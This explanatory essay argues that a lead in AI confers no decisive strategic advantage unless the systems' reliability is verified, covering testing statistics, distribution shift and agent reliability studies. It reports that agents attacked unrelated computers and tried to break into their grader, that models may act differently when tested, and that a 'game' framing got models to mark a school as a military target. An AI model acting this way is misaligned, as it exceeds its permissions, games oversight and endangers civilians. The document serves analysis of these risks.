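# Unverified AI Reliability as a Weakness in Apparent AI Supremacy

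## Why AI dominance depends on reliability

A state, company or coalition may lead all its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) and still not know whether its systems will work when it stakes everything on them. Suppose a government's models come first on every published test of reasoning, programming, cyber operations and weapons design, and its advisers believe that no rival will catch up for two years. The advisers propose using that time to make demands, for instance that rivals open their data centres to inspection and dismantle part of their nuclear forces, while making clear that AI-directed cyberattacks, drones and missile defences are ready if they refuse. The rivals have offered a negotiated settlement, which the advisers think is too generous to the rivals. But the government has never used these systems against an opponent who was fighting back, and it cannot infer from the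 test scores what would happen if it did.

### Who expects AI to confer dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the advisers' idea its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not do so now, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. If the government above can ruin its rivals but cannot stop them from ruining it in return, it has only a deterrent, which several states already have.

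Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case that AI will bring dominance. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that those who have superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the ablest humans at almost every mental task, will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, giving the leader far more advanced weapons than its rivals. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear powers, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage the weapons,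 and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for each missile. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be enough, and finds it plausible that a lead of months would be.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related claim the same year in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as calling on a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". A hostile commentary, Nonzero's *Dario Amodei isn't the hero we need*, quotes more of the plan, which is also a settlement with terms set by the stronger side. The democracies would turn their superiority into a "durable advantage", perhaps an "eternal 1991", and autocracies would share in the technology once they "give up competing with democracies".

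Amodei has since repeated the claim, with growing caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he likened a contest between a country with powerful AI and countries without it to a war between humans and mice, and wrote that he was not sure the nuclear deterrent would hold. Later in 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities because the means of understanding and controlling the systems have not kept up, and that outside evaluators should confirm the safety work. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express observes that the essay would have the United States slow down while widening its lead over China. His estimate of AI's value in a war seems unchanged,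 but he has grown more worried about whether anyone controls it.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 text is still the one to rely on for his position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite it among the sources for the view that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. They also quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which shows that the belief extends beyond essayists.

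Many people reject the idea that a lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) calls a lead of a few months in models effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb the technology. An opinion piece in the same outlet, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, denies that AI has any single threshold beyond which its owner holds a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, as Rendall and colleagues report, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race for superintelligence defeats itself, set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leap in military power must be too fast for rivals to match or interfere with, and it must undermine existing deterrents, especially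 nuclear ones.

These objections concern what AI could do at its best and how soon an army could use it. Even if the believers are right on every count, their conclusion also requires that the systems do what their owner wants when they are needed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make every other source of strength irrelevant. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's proposal for the government to take over the leading laboratories similarly depends on AI remaining controllable.

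Aschenbrenner's examples show how much his argument depends on this premise. He illustrates superior defence with Iran's attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. That is a great success against conventional weapons, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

A decisive strategic advantage over nuclear powers requires near-perfect performance on the first attempt, which a high average score does not guarantee. Suppose a rival has twelve missile submarines at sea, and the leader's AI has a 95% chance of finding and disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all twelve is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Even if the figure for each submarine rises to 99%, there is roughly a one in nine chance that at least one survives to fire. Such a system would be far ahead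 of anything its opponents own, but relying on it might still be reckless.

Using more interceptors could partly compensate for their unreliability, which is presumably why Aschenbrenner wants thousands for each missile. Extra interceptors help as long as they fail independently, but they add very little protection if they all run the same flawed software.

### Capability, reliability and verification

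A hospital's standby generator illustrates the problem, because it too sits idle until people depend on it. Its capability is the power it can deliver when it runs well, and its reliability is how consistently it starts and keeps running when the mains fail, in any season and with the fuel actually in the tank. A generator that could light the whole building but fails to start one time in ten is capable but unreliable, and its unreliability will matter more to the surgeons. Engineers verify the generator by running it under load and recording the results, to gather evidence strong enough to justify relying on it for a stated task.

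For AI, likewise, capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what its users need under the conditions in which they use it. Reliability has to be verified for a stated task because evidence from one use does not automatically apply to another. A model's long record of finding faults in software is a reason to trust it with software, but it is weak evidence of how the model will direct a missile defence against an enemy who has studied it.

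Suppose the hospital received the generator yesterday and nobody has switched it on. Even if it is an excellent machine, the surgeons would be wrong to schedule a heart operation during a planned power cut, because they have no grounds for relying on it. The generator is unverified rather than unreliable, meaning that it may have no defect but its owner doesn't yet know.

The government deciding on its ultimatum must rely on evidence about how its AI will perform, because it cannot know this in advance. If that evidence is weak, the government may be right to hold back even if the AI would have won, and may be reckless to issue the ultimatum even if it goes on to win. Lack of verification therefore hurts the owner even when the system is flawless, because the owner must either forgo a real advantage or gamble without knowing the odds.

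Armies always go to war on incomplete evidence, and they could never have used a new weapon if they had demanded proof that it would work. But verification comes in degrees, and how much of it an AI's owner should want depends on how much damage a failure would do. A commander whose new drone fails on a raid loses the drone and perhaps the raid, while a government whose AI fails halfway through disarming a nuclear power may not get a second attempt.

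A sufficiently intelligent system might help its owner by checking itself and reporting how far to trust it. But the owner would need some independent reason to believe the report, because the system's honesty and self-knowledge are among the things in doubt.

The doubt has four main sources:

- The AI may meet conditions in use that differ from those in which its developers trained and tested it.
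- An opponent may deliberately design inputs or situations that make it fail, and Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that today's leading models are open to clever manipulation.
- The AI may be misaligned, that is, it may pursue aims other than those its developers or users intend.
- No one may yet have used it in a war against a capable enemy, so that its record consists of trials and exercises.

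### Why a lead is easier to see than a fault

The government in the example knows a great deal about its lead. Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, since good scores attract customers and investors. Outsiders use these scores to rank the models and estimate how far ahead the leaders are. The Cipher Brief reports assessments that put open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and a broader estimate of closer to seven months.

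Even these figures are less certain than they appear. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they judge existing assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often wrong. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list how to measure an American lead among their open research questions. They treat converting such a lead into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, which a national AI project could fail even after taking the lead in capability.

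Still, most of the faults have not been measured, though the lead has. Part of the reason is logical. One success, such as breaking into a well-defended network, is enough to show that a model can do something, but not that it will do it every time. A fault that occurs once in a thousand uses will probably be missed in a hundred tests and then appear when the owner runs the system a million times, or under the one set of circumstances that triggers it.

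In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that dangerous tendencies could also arise in training without appearing in testing or small-scale use, because models are known to behave differently under different circumstances. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 lends some support to this warning. By Amodei's account in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a swarm of the company's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers unrelated to their assignment and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small. But skill at breaking into computers raises a model's score in cyber operations, and here the agents used it for attacks nobody had ordered. An owner who measured only this skill would have counted it as part of the lead.

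Government leaders are badly placed to correct for this. They receive rankings in briefings, but they may hear about a rare malfunction only as an engineer's caveat, if at all. Rendall and colleagues fear that decision-makers who do not recognise the limits of their AI will rely too heavily on its judgement, including in crises, when they have the least time to question it.

Looking for the faults also takes time, which shortens the lead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner concedes that making superhuman systems trustworthy will pose new technical problems, and that the leader may have to pause for six months during its fastest progress to get more assurance. This is his main argument for a long lead, since the leader can use part of it for safety, whereas a two-month lead would leave no margin. Yet he also thinks that a lead of mere months might decide everything. A government that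 used a six-month lead to check its AI would therefore lose the advantage it was trying to verify.

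## What testing can establish before a system is needed

The government weighing its ultimatum could test its AI to address doubts about it. Its engineers might run 100 trials of the system that hunts for enemy submarines and see it succeed in all of them. A short calculation shows that 100 successes justify much less confidence than they seem to, though the advisers would probably consider the doubts settled.

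### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one trial. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time would still complete 100 trials without a failure about one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot establish that. One failure in the 100 trials would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

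Most plans need a system to work many times, so the owner should also ask how likely an unbroken run is. Suppose that before the tests it considers every success rate q between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n successes, the probability density of q becomes (n + 1)q^n, which puts most of the weight on high success rates. The chance that the next m trials all succeed is the average of q^m over that density:

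∫₀¹ q^m (n + 1)q^n dq = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With n and m both equal to 100, this is 101/201, or about 50%. The chance that the next trial succeeds is 101/102, or about 99%, so a minister who asks only about the next use will be far too confident that the whole campaign will succeed.

| Clean trials so far | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that the next 100 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
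| 100 | 3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99% |

An owner may object to the uniform prior because it may have good reasons to trust the system before testing. If the owner began by thinking the system as likely as not to be perfect, and otherwise had no idea of the success rate, the same 100 trials would leave it 99.5% confident that the next 100 would succeed. The difference comes entirely from treating perfection as a serious possibility. Doing so is reasonable for a simple switch, but hard to defend for an AI that still fails some ordinary tasks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the more extreme example of someone who wants to conclude that a program will typically run for a million hours before failing, but can test it for only a thousand. That person must essentially have believed the conclusion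 already.

For a 99% chance of disabling all twelve missile submarines in the earlier example, the AI must fail against each one no more than about once in 1,200 attempts. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,600 trials without a failure, and even the formula with the uniform prior requires nearly 1,200. Each trial would have to be a realistic hunt for a submarine whose crew is doing its best to hide, and a navy could probably stage no more than a few dozen of those a year.

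### Which assumptions AI breaks

Both formulas assume that the trials are independent, that they match the conditions in which the owner will use the system, that the system does not change, and that the testers can tell a failure from a success. Tests of light bulbs meet these assumptions fairly well, but all four are harder to meet in tests of AI.

Test designers often produce 100 trials by varying a few scenarios. If they run ten scenarios ten times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the results are closer to ten independent trials than to 100, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to as much as 26%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that failures in the field can also depend on one another and vary more than simple statistical models allow.

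The requirement that trials match the conditions of use is even harder to meet. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment puts on software. They were writing about conventional programs with fairly well-defined inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. Testers therefore have no fixed set of demands to sample. In a war, the enemy would also choose many of the conditions. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

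AI systems also change constantly. Pan and colleagues argue that developers must document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fix may introduce a new fault of any severity, and that engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. If an owner's dominance depends on having the newest model, each upgrade that extends its lead also weakens its evidence of reliability, since most of the test record belongs to the previous version.

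Finally, it may be unclear what counts as a failure. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or return work that looks acceptable but breaks a rule nobody thought to write down. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. They would count a request for human review as a success if the system made it after noticing that its reasoning was incomplete. An owner that records only whether the mission succeeded could therefore overlook many near misses.

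### Why very high reliability is out of reach of testing

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits long before modern AI. A common requirement for critical equipment on civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite, even that rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

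Their central result applies the repeated-success formula to hours instead of trials. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a billion trouble-free hours must therefore first observe a billion trouble-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

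The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculate that engineers testing one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and engineers could learn little about the failure rate from a single failure.

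Finding and removing faults, then extrapolating from the trend, takes too long to be practical. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each further improvement takes longer. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs and found that the last fault that had to be removed for each program to reach the required reliability would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

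A government planning to coerce its rivals needs its systems to work for days or weeks, not to fail only once in a billion hours. It might accept a 1% chance of failure if the alternative looked bad enough, which reduces the required number of trials from billions to thousands. But each trial would have to simulate a war convincingly, which is harder than running flight software day and night. Commanders may also have accepted a higher risk of malfunction from the start. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have laxer safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because protection against an enemy calls for sophisticated technology while protection against the system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. AI that confers dominance would be an extreme case of sophisticated technology.

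### What tests of AI agents have found

The calculations so far assume a flawless record, which current AI agents do not have. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have tried to measure in detail how reliable these agents are, separately from how capable they are.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used the 165 validation questions, which require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

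Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agent's calls to its tools, and changed the format of its data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they had another language model check the record for broken rules. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

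- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts end the same way, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and consume similar resources.
- Robustness covers how well performance holds up under technical faults, changes in data and tools, and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate (calibration), whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right (discrimination), and a combined score.
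- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules (compliance) and how much harm the violations could do.

The measure of consistent outcomes is designed to score how consistent an agent's results are, whether or not it succeeds. An agent with a success rate of q on a task scores (2q − 1)², so five successes out of five and five failures out of five both get the full score of 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. The reasoning is that users can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not one that fails at random.

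Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Every model's outcomes remained inconsistent, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways to tackle a task. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the request.

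Other results were better. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and their violations were seldom severe. Calibration improved noticeably, though on the airline tasks all the agents remained badly overconfident and only the newer Claude models made modest progress. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. If an AI had good calibration but poor discrimination, a commander could use it to estimate accurately that one mission in ten will fail, but not to decide which one to call off.

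A benchmark score can conceal such inconsistency. If an agent succeeds in 90% of independent attempts at a task, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. The chance of at least one success is a fair measure of capability, but a government that has one attempt at each of several targets depends on something closer to the chance of succeeding every time.

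Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each, so another might have given different results. The model that judged safety can make mistakes, and the choice and weighting of metrics are partly subjective. They left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Where they could, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice. They did not test deliberate attacks. Five attempts per task can reveal that an agent is inconsistent but are too few to establish that it is consistent. By the exact version of the rule of three, five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure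 rate of up to 45%.

None of these agents was directing a war, and the newest dates from May 2026, so the study cannot establish how reliable a later military system will be. But it does undermine the assumption that capable systems are automatically reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Even if a future superintelligent system stopped failing, its owner would still have to find that out. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 trials without a failure just to show, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts.

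Tests by the research organisation METR help separate what a model can do from what its owner can count on. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length it completes 80% of the time. If a model ran a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work in a task, a 50% horizon of ten hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. Real models need not follow this pattern exactly, but an owner who needs 99% reliability should not plan around the 50% figure.

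### Whether proof, redundancy or simulation can close the gap

If ordinary testing cannot justify enough confidence in a system, its owner might turn to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a given property. This seems the most promising alternative because a proof can cover every possible input at once. Engineers can prove, for instance, that a program will never issue a command unless two of its modules agree, or that the finished code matches its specification.

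Such a proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, so it holds in reality only as far as the description is accurate. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they found the methods and tools much improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. Developers of large AI models, however, train them mainly to perform well.

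The deeper difficulty is knowing what to prove. A specification for the submarine hunter would have to define mathematically what a submarine looks like to every sensor in every sea condition, including when its crew uses tactics not yet invented. Engineers who could write that complete definition would have little need for a learning system. Proof can help more with limits on what the AI may do. Rabanser and colleagues' open research questions include enclosing an agent in a small, verifiable program that checks its outputs. Such a program might guarantee that the AI never fires outside a set area, but not that the AI finds all twelve submarines.

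Redundancy means having several systems do the same job, so that one can fail without disaster. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on every decision. Each program gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the vote goes wrong only if at least two err together. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is about three times the square of one in a million, or three in a trillion. At one run per second, the voting system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

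Multiplying the programs' failure rates is valid only if their errors are independent, and Butler and Finelli show that engineers cannot establish this by experiment for very reliable systems. Joint failures should be so rare that testers could run the programs together for 100 years, see none, and still be wrong about how often they happen. John Knight and Nancy Leveson were able to observe joint failures when they ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and they found far more than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by teams who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. They grant that using different versions improves reliability, but by much less than the multiplication suggests. AI agents may benefit even less. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on the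 same model strongly tended to fail together. A later section explains how such shared faults can make a whole plan fail.

The remaining option is simulation, which has gained most from technical progress. Computers are cheap, AI is easy to copy, and a government could run its submarine hunter through a million simulated searches in the time it takes to arrange one at sea. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that even extreme reliability can be tested when a system rarely receives real inputs and each test is quick. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 16 days of testing to meet the standard that takes a flight-control system more than a million years.

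A million simulated searches without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million, but only inside the simulator. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very large simulated tests have become feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software is sound and whether it marks answers reliably. Their earlier paper suggests a cautious way to include such doubts, by assuming that the system fails whenever a key assumption is false. If the navy's experts think there is a 5% chance that the simulator misrepresents how submarines hide, the government should allow for a failure probability of about 5%. More simulated searches would not reduce that figure, but a few dozen hunts for real submarines might, because they would test the simulator as well as the AI.

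The owner can combine proofs, redundant systems, simulations and sea trials, but Littlewood and Strigini found that combining evidence usually justifies only somewhat stronger claims. How much engineers can establish depends on the system, and Littlewood and Strigini did not set a universal limit, though some readers supposed they had. An owner can raise the limit by choosing a simple design that changes little between versions and is easy to test. A government that did so might have to give up some of the capability that put it ahead.

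## Failure in unfamiliar conditions

A navy will mostly test its submarine-hunting system against its own submarines, in waters it knows, with all its satellites and radio links working. A war would change all three. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which its owner uses it. It can make a system fail even if every component works as designed and nobody tampers with it.

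### How a learned pattern breaks

Suppose the government also needs to find its rival's mobile missile launchers. Its engineers train an image detector on thousands of photographs, most of them showing the government's own launchers on a desert range. Training adjusts the detector to match the photographs' labels as often as possible, using any regularity that helps. Some regularities are features of the launcher, such as its length and the shape of its cab, but others are accidental. For example, if the crews drove into position shortly before the photographer arrived, fresh tyre tracks lead to nearly every launcher, and the detector may learn to find tracks because they are easier to see than the vehicle.

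The engineers hold back some photographs for testing, but these come from the same range as the training photographs, so a detector that finds tracks scores as well as one that recognises launchers. The difference appears only when conditions change, such as on a paved road or under trees, where a launcher leaves no visible tracks and the track-finding detector misses it.

In unfamiliar conditions, an image detector may give a wrong answer with high confidence. A typical detector scores an image against the categories it has learned and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Unless its designers add a way to flag unfamiliar scenes, it may rate a forest clearing without tracks as 97% likely to be empty, even if the clearing is occupied.

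Suppose the detector finds 98% of launchers in the desert and 60% in forests. The engineers test it on 1,000 photographs of launchers, 900 of them taken in the desert, but the rival keeps 40 of its 50 launchers in forests.

| Terrain | Detection rate | Test photographs | Found in test | Rival's launchers | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 98% | 900 | 882 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Forest | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
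| Total | | 1,000 | 942 (94.2%) | 50 | 33.8 (67.6%) |

An adviser who sees only the score of 94.2% will expect the detector to miss about three launchers, but it will probably miss 16. The detector performs as well in each terrain as it did in the test, but the average hid its weakness in forest because desert made up nine tenths of the test and makes up only a fifth of the terrain in the war. Leaving out the forest photographs would have made the test worse but raised the score to 98%.

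Reporting a separate score for each terrain would expose this particular problem, but engineers can report scores only for conditions they thought to include. If they didn't consider road tunnels and the rival hides launchers there, they will have no score for that condition.

The detector's success would also change the conditions. After the first search, the surviving launchers would be the ones it had missed, nearly all of them in forests. A second search of the same places would probably find well under 60% of them, since whatever hid them the first time would still be there.

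The US Air Force had a similar experience in 2021 with an experimental detector trained to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that when the detector was tested on several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, found the confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. HotHardware says that the program had done well in perfect conditions but gives no figure, so it is unclear how far the accuracy fell. The testers also changed the angle and the number of missiles together, which makes it hard to tell which change lowered the accuracy.

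More varied training images would probably have helped. HotHardware points out that developers of self-driving cars can easily collect such images, whereas photographs of Chinese and Russian missiles are scarce, and it suggests using computer-generated ones. These can show a missile from any angle and in any weather, but their designers still have to know what the missile looks like and where its crew would put it.

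### Why war produces such changes

*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, treats AI as a cheap way to make predictions, meaning to fill in missing information from existing data. A prediction helps a decision-maker only when combined with data that resemble the case at hand and judgment about what outcomes are worth. An online retailer has both because it sees millions of similar purchases and wants to make a profit, but armies often lack one or both.

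Goldfarb and Lindsay recommend dividing work between people and machines according to the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment. If the data are good and the goal is clear, an army can automate the task. If the data are good but the judgment is difficult, people and machines should work together. If the data are poor and the judgment is difficult, people should decide. They call the remaining case, a clear goal with poor data, premature automation. The submarine hunter belongs in this category because its goal of finding all twelve submarines is clear, but no navy has a record of anyone doing it. The ultimatum as a whole is harder because the government must also judge how much risk of retaliation its demands are worth, which more data would not settle.

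They conclude that AI is likely to bring uncertainty and organisational friction to war, rather than rapid robotic campaigns and decisive shifts in power. Their argument about data doesn't fully support this conclusion, since a side with poor data may still beat a side with worse data. But having the better army is not enough for a government that wants to disarm a nuclear rival.

Data is scarcest for the war that matters most to such a government, a full-scale war between major nuclear powers. No such war has been fought, so developers must borrow data from smaller ones. Ukraine offers the richest record of drone fighting, but Fakti.bg's *WSJ* notes that Ukrainian troops often work from prepared positions and know roughly where the enemy is, while American units have to carry everything with them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*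 adds that AI there improves particular functions, such as recognising targets and steering a drone, but does not yet run fully autonomous systems. The Ukrainian record is much less useful for developing AI that will direct a whole campaign than for developing drone navigation.

New equipment on either side can make incoming data differ from the training data. A rival's new missile has a shape that no training image contains, and a better camera on the owner's side changes how everything looks in the images the detector receives. Damaged communications change the data as well. If a system combines reports from satellites, radar and drones, and half the reports stop arriving, it may treat the missing reports as a sign that nothing is there. Opponents also move, disperse and change their routines to survive, even if they know nothing about AI and aren't trying to deceive it.

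Armies could look for these weaknesses before relying on a system, but they are adopting some kinds of AI faster than they can test them. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) makes this complaint about large language models. The American military has used machine vision in targeting since 2021 and added large language models later. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that models from civilian research may end up in weapons without rigorous validation.

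### What broader training has improved

Developers have made models far more robust to some changes by training them on more varied data. OpenAI's image model CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared it with an older kind of network trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both correctly labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's own test pictures. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the older network fell to 25.2% and CLIP to 60.2%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, the older network scored 32.6% and CLIP 72.3%.

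An owner who compared only the ImageNet scores would have judged the two systems equal. The comparison is also evidence against brittleness being a permanent feature of AI, since the Air Force's detector was trained far more narrowly than today's general models.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang et al., 2022) traced the improvement mainly to the diversity of the training images. The internet is full of sketches, so sketches were probably more familiar to CLIP than to its competitor. If this explanation is right, broad training helps by making more conditions familiar, and it should help least with data the internet lacks, such as the sound of a rival's newest submarine.

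Newer models can also use written descriptions. A model given an intelligence report on a new launcher might recognise the vehicle without having seen a picture of it. Researchers have measured robustness to changes in drawing style, viewpoint and background, and to newly collected photographs. Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents with technical faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions. These are everyday changes, so good results on them are only indirect evidence of how AI would perform with unfamiliar weapons or a broken military network.

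### Frontier models and military targets

Despite their broad training, models performed inconsistently on a military task. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of the evaluation company Vals AI asked commercial models to identify people and targets in aerial images. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

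The study had three parts:

- For drone targeting, the researchers built a three-dimensional battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets as seen from attack and observation drones.
- In a long battlefield survey, models reported whether people were visible at each location. Strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then saw pictures of the casualties.
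- For satellite targeting, models marked and ranked military targets in real images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

Most models did as they were asked in the drone test. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses to plain requests, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%. These rates measure compliance and may include many correct answers, since marking a tank also counts. Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. It did find clear errors, including boxes that Opus 5.5 drew around ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in one scene, but these examples don't show how often such errors occur.

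The results for the school come closest to an error rate, because the building is known to be a school. The researchers showed each model the Minab images 32 times. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times and OpenAI's models never did. When the researchers then told the models that they were playing a game, Opus 5.5 selected the school 23 times, and three OpenAI models selected it 9, 11 and 13 times.

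The OpenAI results show that a clean record can be weak evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, no errors in 32 independent trials would put the error rate below about 9%. Adding one claim about a game, without changing the photographs, raised the error rate to between 28% and 41%. The 32 trials were also repeated looks at one place, so they provide little evidence of how the same models would treat a school in another town.

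Describing the task as a game may have changed what the models would do rather than what they recognised. There is less reason to spare a building if it is imaginary, and Vals AI chose the wording partly to overcome refusals. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half the models identified targets at once and almost all did so when told it was for a game. Engineers would fix a lapse in restraint differently from an error in recognition, but either would make a commander's list of targets depend on how someone phrased the request.

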